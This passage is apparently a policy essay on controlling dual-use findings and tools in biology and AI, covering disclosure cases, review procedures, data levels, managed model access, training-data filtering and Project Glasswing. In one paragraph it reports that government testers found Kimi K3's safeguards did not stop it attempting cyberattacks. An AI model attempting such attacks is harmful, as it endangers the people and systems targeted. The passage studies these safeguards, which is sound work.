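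Britain has no general law on dual-use research. Its main funders of biology and medicine have asked applicants since 2005 to consider whether others could misuse their work, and the question can apply to software as easily as to experiments. Other British rules, like the American rule on entities of concern, mostly concern who receives sensitive knowledge. Many foreign students and researchers need government clearance before they work in certain fields, and sending controlled technical information abroad can require an export licence.

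China regulates the research more directly. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China can carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. The law's definition of biotechnology research includes scientific work aimed at understanding or redesigning living things, so it could plausibly apply to computational design. Ethics rules that took effect in December 2023 also require review of research that may endanger health or the environment, even if it involves no human subjects. Neither the law nor the ethics rules are aimed at synthetic chemicals, which China controls through its chemical weapons and export laws.

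The European Union relies heavily on export control. Its 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, software and technical information, including files sent electronically. It lists pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. But it exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, which can be theoretical. A computational study of how molecules act on the body might qualify as basic research, but a drug company's search for particular molecules would have a weaker claim because it has a practical aim.

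In 2012, the Dutch government applied these rules to a scientific paper, telling Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the H5N1 manuscript to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. The research centre in Rotterdam then challenged the requirement, and in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, finding that neither exemption applied. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

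## How do researchers and journals decide what to release?

The law rarely settles what a scientist may publish, and the 2026 US policy only suggests that journals consider reviewing risky manuscripts, so authors, editors and the people they choose to consult make most of the decisions. A protein-design study led by Microsoft and published in *Science* in October 2025 shows how such a decision can go when the authors have plenty of time, money and official attention. The study found that AI-altered designs exposed a gap in the software that screens DNA orders. The screening companies have since patched it.

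### A warning and a repair

The work began as a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington in October 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, wrote a technical report dated October 27, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, attended the workshop. In *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Horvitz recalls McKelvey holding the paper and saying, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

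The team followed this advice. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that a small group at the workshop recognised the gap as a zero-day flaw. The team then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Four suppliers took part in the tests. The companies fixed their software while Horvitz and Wittmann tested the fixes. The Tech reports that the patched software caught almost all of the designs that worried the team. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

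This was coordinated disclosure, but it took ten months, much longer than the 90 days software companies usually get. At the illustrative rates in the waiting-time model, a secret has an 85% chance of lasting ten months in the specialist field and about a 1 in 22,000 chance in the crowded one. The team chose when to publish, and nothing in Horvitz's account suggests that an outside discovery forced the timing. Perhaps few people were looking, although the design tools were available to everyone, or perhaps others found the gap and kept quiet.

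The team could also tell people who were able to fix the problem, which is unusual. DNA suppliers already had a consortium of more than 40 companies, and they could repair their own software without explaining the flaw to the public. Ekins and Urbina had no such option in 2022, because their problem lay in chemistry, which no company could fix with a software update. The officials who asked for the list of molecules had no obvious way to use it to fix the problem either.

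### Too vague to reproduce

Once the patches were in use, the authors had to decide what to tell everyone else. They spent weeks consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted the authors to withhold some information.

The general finding first became public in a December 2024 preprint, which Microsoft lists among the project's publications. That was about 14 months after McKelvey's warning and ten months before the *Science* paper. Because the gap was already public, the journal could influence only how much detail came out and on what terms.

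*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, and pointed out that the authors wanted to prevent hostile people from replicating the work. *Science* had reason to object, because a security paper that nobody can check may give false confidence in a patch. But any methods section that helped a colleague would also have helped an attacker.

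The solution was to publish a general description of the work and leave the rest with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access must give their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can include a promise of confidentiality. The rules also cover how IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and who takes over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

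The plan to redact the H5N1 papers lacked such a private channel, but the Microsoft team had one ready before publication. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed a tiered arrangement for an information hazard.

The scheme still depends on a committee's judgement of strangers. It should stop an anonymous crank, but may have more trouble with a trained scientist who has a real laboratory post and a plausible purpose, like the people in the five cases Anthropic described. It is also expensive, and few authors can endow a charity to look after their supplementary files. Jamie Yassif of NTI, the nonprofit that analysed the US screening policy, warned at a National Academies workshop in April 2025 that academics and small start-ups cannot afford to build such access systems, and that government funders would have to help.

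### What was left to protect?

The tiers could not keep the tools from anyone, because the study used open-source design software. They also did not hide the idea, which the preprint and the paper both announced. A skilled person now knows that the general weakness once existed and could use similar software to look for it. As with the toxin search, the general finding is much easier to rediscover than the particular results.

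The withheld material is the part that would save someone work. It probably matters least to an expert who could produce similar designs and most to someone who could use the data and code but not recreate them. It also becomes less useful as suppliers install the patches. Microsoft says that suppliers have adopted these globally, but the patches cover "almost all" of the designs rather than all of them, and they don't protect a company that hasn't installed them.

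The ten months of silence probably did more for security than the tiers do now. While the gap was open, publishing could have exposed it before anyone had a fix. By October 2025, the paper mostly described a problem the companies had dealt with. The tiers are still useful because they let *Science* publish a study that selected outsiders can check. A maker of screening software who gets access through IBBIS can study the protein data and build on them, which nobody outside Google could do with its hidden circuits.

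Microsoft presents the arrangement as a model for sensitive research in other fields, including chemistry. Those fields could adopt the tiers fairly easily if they had the money, but not the private repair, which requires a weakness that a known group of people can fix.

### The most cautious reviewer

James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, was one of the study's authors. At the April 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he described how the team's report was reviewed. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on their tolerance for risk. The least tolerant could have "outsized influence", because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Diggans spoke six months before the *Science* paper appeared, and seems to have meant the review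 of the earlier preprint, not the one by the journal's referees.

This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. When any one reviewer can have a passage removed, the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone.

Suppose ten reviewers judge a detail independently. Each has a 10% chance of objecting if it is harmless and a 40% chance if it is dangerous. The result depends heavily on how many objections it takes to remove the detail:

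| Objections needed | Chance of removing a harmless detail | Chance of removing a dangerous detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 6 (a majority) | Under 0.1% | 17% |

These percentages are only illustrative, and real reviewers with similar training would tend to make the same mistakes. But they suggest that a single veto is reasonable only when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. For lesser dangers, requiring a second objection would allow much more harmless research to be published while letting through few real hazards. A majority vote would miss most dangers that only a minority of experts can see.

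By contrast, outside experts agreed fairly easily when EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that makes AI models of proteins, asked them to judge one of its models before release. The company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and leave aside imagined ones, which Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale thought might explain the agreement. That may be a good way to run a review, but it may also have produced agreement by excluding the risks that experts argue about. The risks of an untested computational result are mostly hypothetical, so a review like this could exclude most of them.

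Diggans thought the underlying difficulty was that "you really can't ground-truth a lot of these" concerns. Nobody can responsibly make suspicious proteins to test whether they work as weapons, so nothing ever proves a cautious reviewer wrong. Héctor García Martin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run some risky experiments under strict controls. These experiments might settle a few arguments, but they would turn untested guesses into confirmed results, which are rarer and more dangerous. Diggans asked instead for a shared vocabulary and more formal norms about what counts as a significant information hazard.

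### Forms, trigger questions and committees

RAND's biosecurity staff wrote one such set of norms for their own projects, the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Before a project starts, the lead scientist fills in a form, which takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the work is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind, or make an existing hazard worse. A scientist who answers "yes" or "maybe" has to describe the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and what benefits the information could bring.

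If managers approve the project, the scientist completes a second form within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint. This form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publishing, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

Answers to some of the questions become scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. A grid combines the two scores and points to one of four outcomes: publish normally, publish without the hazardous methods or data, share the results only with people who need them, or do not do the research. For example, a likelihood score of 3 and a harm score of 2 lead to publication without the hazardous methods or data. Managers can call in a panel that includes outside experts, but the managers make the final decision.

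The procedure is sensible and quick, and because it starts early, scientists have less time to become attached to a result. Its weak point is the first question, which the toxin researchers would presumably have answered "no" in good faith before the invitation from Spiez. A manager might notice what the scientist missed, but only if the manager has had more reason to think about misuse.

RAND's staff admit that the grid is crude. It gives a 0.01% chance the same score as a 1% chance, which is a hundred times higher, so they advise extra care with unlikely disasters. One expert they consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with people who need to know. Ekins had refused to hand over the list of molecules for much the same reason.

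The workshop produced ideas but no agreed procedure. The most practical was a tiered review in which nearly all computational biology would pass quickly, and work that drew a "yes" to one of a few key questions would be reviewed more closely. Several participants also liked "if-then" commitments, in which developers decide in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Such commitments could reduce arguments between cautious and relaxed reviewers, because they would agree on the threshold before anyone had a paper to defend.

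Setting the threshold is harder. One participant proposed taking precautions if there is a 50% chance that a pool of candidates contains something highly concerning. Almost any long list would meet that threshold. If only one prediction in 50,000 were right, a list as long as the toxin team's 40,000 would have a 55% chance of containing at least one real danger. A rule about whole pools would therefore cover most large computational searches, including many whose individual results are almost useless to someone seeking to misuse them.

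Another participant wanted reviewers to consider what a paper adds to earlier ones. If one study shows how to get from A to B and a new one shows how to get from B to C, the reviewer should ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. Google's quantum secret leaked in roughly this way, through a key idea in a paper about something else. This is a good question, but a reviewer can answer it only if they know the other pieces, and in Google's case one of them was still secret.

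Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, concentrates on who decides and what record they leave. The proposal is for research on AI safety, though little in it is specific to that field. A team that wants to withhold something has to convene a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a form with five parts:

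- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the harm is and how bad it could be;
- whether removing details or controlling access would reduce the risk;
- how much the team will release, from everything to nothing for now;
- a date or condition for reconsidering.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records what kind of material the team withheld, when it will reconsider the decision and who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision, which sends it to a second committee where at least half the members are new.

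This puts the burden of proof on the people who want secrecy, whereas Diggans's reviewers could remove a passage just by remaining unhappy with it. The deadline is also valuable, because without one an untested fear can keep a file closed indefinitely. But the public log is riskier than Navaie allows, because the proposal assumes that a restriction will still work after it and its basic reason are announced. Google's secret did not last long after the company's announcement. A log entry would reveal less than Google did, but a searchable list of everything experts found too dangerous to print would still show people where to look.

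### How soon would someone else find it?

None of these procedures gives a separate answer to the question that routine search makes most important.

| Procedure | Who decides | Closest it comes to ease of rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| RAND forms | The organisation's managers | Asks about novelty and accessibility |
| National Academies workshop ideas | Left open | Considers how easy a tool is to use |
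| Navaie's committee | At least three named people | Sets a date or condition for reconsidering |

RAND's second form comes closest. There is less reason to keep a finding secret if it isn't new or if anyone can already look it up. But a new result can become easy to find within a month. The protein-design team's finding was new in 2023, but the software needed to repeat it was already free.

The scores could even lead managers to the wrong decision. For example, two findings might each have a 30% chance of leading to misuse if the team publishes them. Other people are about to discover the first one anyway, so withholding it would only lower that chance to 28%. The second is hard to discover, so withholding it would lower the chance to 3%. If managers score the danger of publishing, both findings get the same score and the same treatment, although withholding the second reduces the chance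 of misuse by more than 13 times as much. Managers need to compare the risk with and without publication.

Workshop participants listed seven areas for judging computational research, including its benefits, its predictive power and how easily an unskilled person could use it. The list omits how soon someone else would get the same result. Ease of use affects this, because more people can use a tool that needs little expertise, and any of them might make the same discovery. The participants treated ease of use only as a reason for caution, although it may also make caution less effective. Some participants worried that AI systems could gather scattered, obscure facts into something usable. Those facts are already in print, which suggests that a finding may need a second review years after publication.

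None of the five parts of Navaie's form covers rediscovery. A committee could allow for it by setting an early reconsideration date for a finding that others will probably reach soon, but the form doesn't include an instruction to do so. Withholding a finding can stop making a difference long before the finding is safe to release, because others may already have made it public.

Reviewers may leave out the question of whether somebody else will publish the finding soon, because it is hard to answer and easy to abuse. An author with a career at stake is the wrong person to judge this. An independent reviewer could at least ask whether the work used public tools and data, and whether it needed unusual insight.

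### Papers and models that nobody reviews

All of this assumes that someone reviews the work before its release. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that developers can release an AI model before they submit a paper, alongside a preprint, or on their own website without a paper. He said many of the people who build these tools "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process".

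Preprint servers at least receive a manuscript before the public can read it. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated how much worrying material these servers might be handling. They collected 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 and used a keyword search to pick out 2,361. A language model then scored the newest 1,000 of those and flagged 232 for content related to dual-use concerns.

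If the older papers were similar, the model would have flagged about 550 preprints, or 1% of the total. That is roughly 27 times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group's editors flagged papers between 2005 and 2008. The comparison is weak evidence about whether biology has become more dangerous, because the model flagged sensitive subject matter while the editors flagged papers that might do harm. The model's count is more useful for estimating workload. A server that sent every flagged paper to a human expert would send about five a week, which seems manageable.

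The survey can't show how many of those papers deserved a flag. Sharma and colleagues examined only titles and abstracts, although the most important details are usually in the methods, supplementary files and code, and they had no large-scale check by human experts. When the main model scored the same papers three times, its answers were too inconsistent for firm conclusions on any of the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues also stress that the flags measure what information is available, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm. A keyword search can also miss a paper that describes a familiar danger in unfamiliar words, which is a particular problem for software that designs things nobody has named.

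Even with a good filter, a server can only refuse a paper. The author can then post it elsewhere, and a hazardous finding can do damage from any site. The pandemic ban on computational COVID predictions could work despite this because it was only meant to keep doubtful claims off two trusted sites.

Workshop participants disagreed about where release was riskiest. Some feared code-sharing sites most, because users can copy a program, change it and pass it on within minutes. Others replied that much of the code there is badly documented and hard to run. Most accepted that open release is effectively irreversible, since a journal can withdraw an article but can't recall the copies.

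RAND's forms apply only to its own staff, and a review committee binds only the laboratories and journals that adopt it. *Science* could insist on its terms because the Microsoft team wanted to publish there. None of these controls apply to an outsider who finds a result with public software and posts it the same evening. Funders can influence some of the people whom journals can't. The Bio Funders Compact, which NTI launched in 2024, encourages governments, foundations and investors to review a project's biosecurity risks before paying for it. Yassif said that this could catch problems before the research happens, especially outside the United States. It would work best for projects that need a laboratory or a large computing budget, since a routine search may cost so little that nobody needs a grant to run it.

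## Is it better to restrict the data and tools than the findings?

Governments and developers can try to prevent hazardous findings by controlling the data that AI models learn from, the specialised models themselves, and the help that general AI systems give. Restricting a tool keeps back every hazardous result it could produce, including results nobody has thought to look for, whereas withholding a paper keeps back only one finding.

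That wider reach is also the main drawback, because restricting a tool burdens all its users, most of whom want to do something useful, and not just the few who would have needed a withheld finding. Restricting a tool also stops working once people can get an equivalent one elsewhere.

### New data on dangerous viruses

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes the most detailed plan for controlling data. It would sort data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), explains the levels. They are unrelated to the safety levels of biological laboratories, despite the similar names.

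| Level | Data covered | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | Anyone |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access |
| 2 | Data on worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | People with approval for a particular use |
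| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | People who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system to which they bring their own software. They could take results out only after a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already handles health records this way.

The rules would apply only to new data, which is realistic because nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write both papers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

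Restricting new data amounts to withholding findings, because a table of laboratory measurements is a finding. But routine search can't reproduce those measurements, so this kind of withholding is the least likely to be made ineffective by search.

The plan depends on AI models needing such data, and there is good evidence that they do. The training data for Evo 2, about nine trillion letters of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins. Both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses.

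Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a cleaner test by training the same kind of protein model with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. Without viral data, increasing model size produced only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% for other proteins.

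The models therefore learned most of what they knew about viruses from viral data, and could not have worked it out from the rest of biology. The researchers tested only one model design, trained each version once, and measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Two of the researchers also helped write the companion paper on data levels, so the study isn't wholly independent support for the plan.

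Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence, without laboratory measurements of its traits. If models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American dual-use rules for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same words to define levels 1 to 4. Imperiale, a co-author of the *Science* article, had objected to that wording years earlier. The companion paper calls for an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace it with objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities. The board would also have to decide how much belongs in level 1. As written, level 1 includes new genetic sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants,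 and health agencies and farm laboratories routinely produce such sequences.

Restricting data would slow some useful research. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and applicants can rarely appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They also want Congress to pay for a secure system that small laboratories can use, because systems with enough computing power to train AI are expensive. The restrictions would cover privately funded scientists, whom the 2026 US policy mostly leaves out. However, they would work poorly unless other countries with major laboratories adopted them too.

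The plan lifts the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. This exemption seems essential, because doctors and vaccine developers need data quickly then. But that is also when scientists produce the most data on a dangerous virus, and nobody could take those data back once they were released.

None of this would have affected the 2022 toxin search. It concerned chemicals, and Ekins and Urbina said others could repeat it with free data.

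### Hosting a model instead of releasing it

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives everyone a complete working copy. The developer can instead host the model on a server and let people send it requests. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend lighter checks for people who use a hosted model than for people who download one, and stricter checks for more hazardous tools.

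| Risk of misuse | Who could download the full model | Who could use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

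The lightest check might require only an email address from a university or company. For stricter checks, the provider might look at an identity document and the person's publications, or confirm a grant. These checks are less strict than those DNA suppliers use for their most sensitive orders, because a digital design is further from causing harm than a physical product.

Hosting a model lets the provider notice unusual patterns of use and refuse particular requests. It can also widen access, because many scientists lack the computers or technical skill to run a model themselves. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and lets people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation download the weights.

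The framework covers software that designs small molecules, so it could apply to tools like the one in the 2022 search. Ekins and Urbina could still have run theirs, because they owned it and any reasonable check would have approved a company developing drugs for rare diseases. But managed access could reduce the number of other people able to run such a search. In the crowded field of the waiting-time model, cutting the number of groups from 100 to 20 would lengthen the average wait for a rediscovery from one month to five. The chance of two months passing without a rediscovery would rise from 14% to 67%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the other 80 groups can't get a comparable tool.

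At present, the data and tools are often publicly available. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers typically release the weights of specialised biological models, which are smaller than general AI systems and easier to train and share. Many journals and funders also require scientists to make their data and tools public, so a developer who restricts a model may have trouble publishing a paper about it.

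Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks on applicants' legitimacy also tend to work against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person, not an automatic system, to judge each applicant. Another said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

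Even checks with a small error rate could reject many legitimate scientists. If one in 10,000 applicants is malicious and the checks wrongly reject 2% of the others, the provider would turn away about 200 legitimate scientists for every malicious applicant, whether or not it caught that applicant. That may be acceptable for a tool that could contribute to a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary drug-design program. Giving rejected applicants hosted access would reduce the harm but cost more, which is one reason Carter and Butchello want funders to support shared platforms.

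### Leaving material out of training

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can first remove hazardous material from its training data. They have to decide this before release, because they cannot monitor or recall the model once people have downloaded it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by removing documents related to biological threats from language models' training data. The filtered models did worse on hazardous questions, and the effect was harder to undo than safeguards added after training.

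Leaving data out of a model hinders everyone who needs the missing knowledge, whatever their purpose. A protein model that performs poorly on viruses is also a poor tool for designing vaccines. In chemistry, the harm could be greater, since drug companies use toxicity predictions to reject unsafe medicines. Viral data are easier to leave out because they add little to a model's performance on other proteins. Developers also have to guess what to remove, as Pannu told Axios, because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk.

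Maiwald and colleagues found that excluding data is not a lasting safeguard on its own while those data remain public. They treated this finding as an information hazard. Much like the toxin researchers, they published it but withheld their trained models, the filtered data and some of their code. They published it because it shows the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data.

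Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has measured what exclusion did to one of its own products. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws:

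| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. A model that learns to write and repair software probably learns much of what it needs to attack software too, so removing explicit hacking material leaves most of the ability in place.

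Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by almost five points and the released one trails it by about the same amount. But the cuts kept little from an attacker, who could download DeepSeek's model instead. They would matter much more if every developer of open models made similar cuts.

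The cuts seem to have made the model only slightly less useful. The released version scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just below the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Estimating the loss properly would also require the uncut version's score on that test.

### Refusals and access for checked users

General AI systems have too many users for a company to interview each one, so developers train the systems to refuse hazardous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. A refusal can apply to a result that no scientist has published or even found, because it depends on what the user asks for. Refusals can't do much about specialised software like the program Urbina used, which scores molecules whatever the user's purpose.

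A vaccine researcher and an attacker may also ask the same question, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker gets in the researcher's way. AI companies have responded by relaxing the limits for people they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. In November 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. OpenAI's similar scheme for biology, Rosalind Biodefense, is open to trusted developers and government partners working on biodefence and public health.

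These arrangements depend on the company running the model. When the US and British governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST. It was less skilled than the best closed models, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Another model's refusals may partly explain that gap. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder points out in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If this conjecture is right, limiting one model's answers can also keep knowledge out of models that learn from it. The protection didn't last long in this case, since within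 months Moonshot's next model more than doubled K3's score on the company's own hacking test.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders at about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

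This approach treats the tool as the hazard and shares the findings quickly with whoever can fix the problems. It suits a tool that can produce thousands of dangerous results, because nobody could debate each one separately. It also works only for a limited time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

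Defenders could be using that time better, because repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had fixed 629 of them, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026). That is about 90 repairs a month since April, and at that pace the rest would take another four years. Anthropic may be undercounting repairs, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but the backlog is still much too large to clear before rivals catch up.

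Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Others received reports that wasted their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by an analysis in November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still under assessment. Anthropic also found a significant flaw, which the maintainers fixed in October, but somebody had to read all the reports to find the important ones.

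Companies with their own security staff have done better. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed partly to these companies repairing their own code. Early access therefore helps most where defenders have people ready to act on it. Volunteer projects might now benefit more from money for repairs than from a better tool for finding flaws.

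Defenders in biology would have even more trouble using a head start. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that delaying a model's release is worthwhile only if people use the delay to reduce the danger. That could mean updating the software that screens DNA orders or checking that diagnostic tests still work. The expertise is spread across hospitals, universities, public-health laboratories and DNA suppliers, so a programme limited to a few large partners would miss much of it.

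Biological assessments also need more time. A White House order of June 2026 lets AI companies voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, to assess its effect on cybersecurity. Trump and colleagues think biological assessments may take weeks or months, and would end the delay when defenders have finished a defined task, not on a fixed date. That is sensible when only one company has such a model, but if a rival is about to publish the weights of a similar one, the defenders will have to finish before it does.

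### Companies as gatekeepers

A company that restricts its model decides who counts as a defender, and it may profit from the decision. Carter and Butchello note that many developers of biological tools already limit access to protect their business. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a restriction is for safety, profit or both. Selective access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors, even if the company chose them for good reasons.

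Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to check such decisions from outside. The security expert Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2017 study of browser flaws, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic was withholding details and just saying "trust us". Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If Schneier is right, keeping Mythos from the public protected less than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws from the public, but an independent auditor could still examine them in confidence.

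Public rules could limit this power. Under the data-level plan, an independent board would set the rules and scientists could appeal its decisions. Trump and colleagues want AI companies to publish what kind of ability justifies a delay, who may take part and what would end the delay, and later to report what defenders changed. These requirements would expose a restriction that had achieved nothing and make it harder for a company to keep one after the danger had passed. They would also take time to agree on, and until then the companies will keep choosing the defenders themselves.
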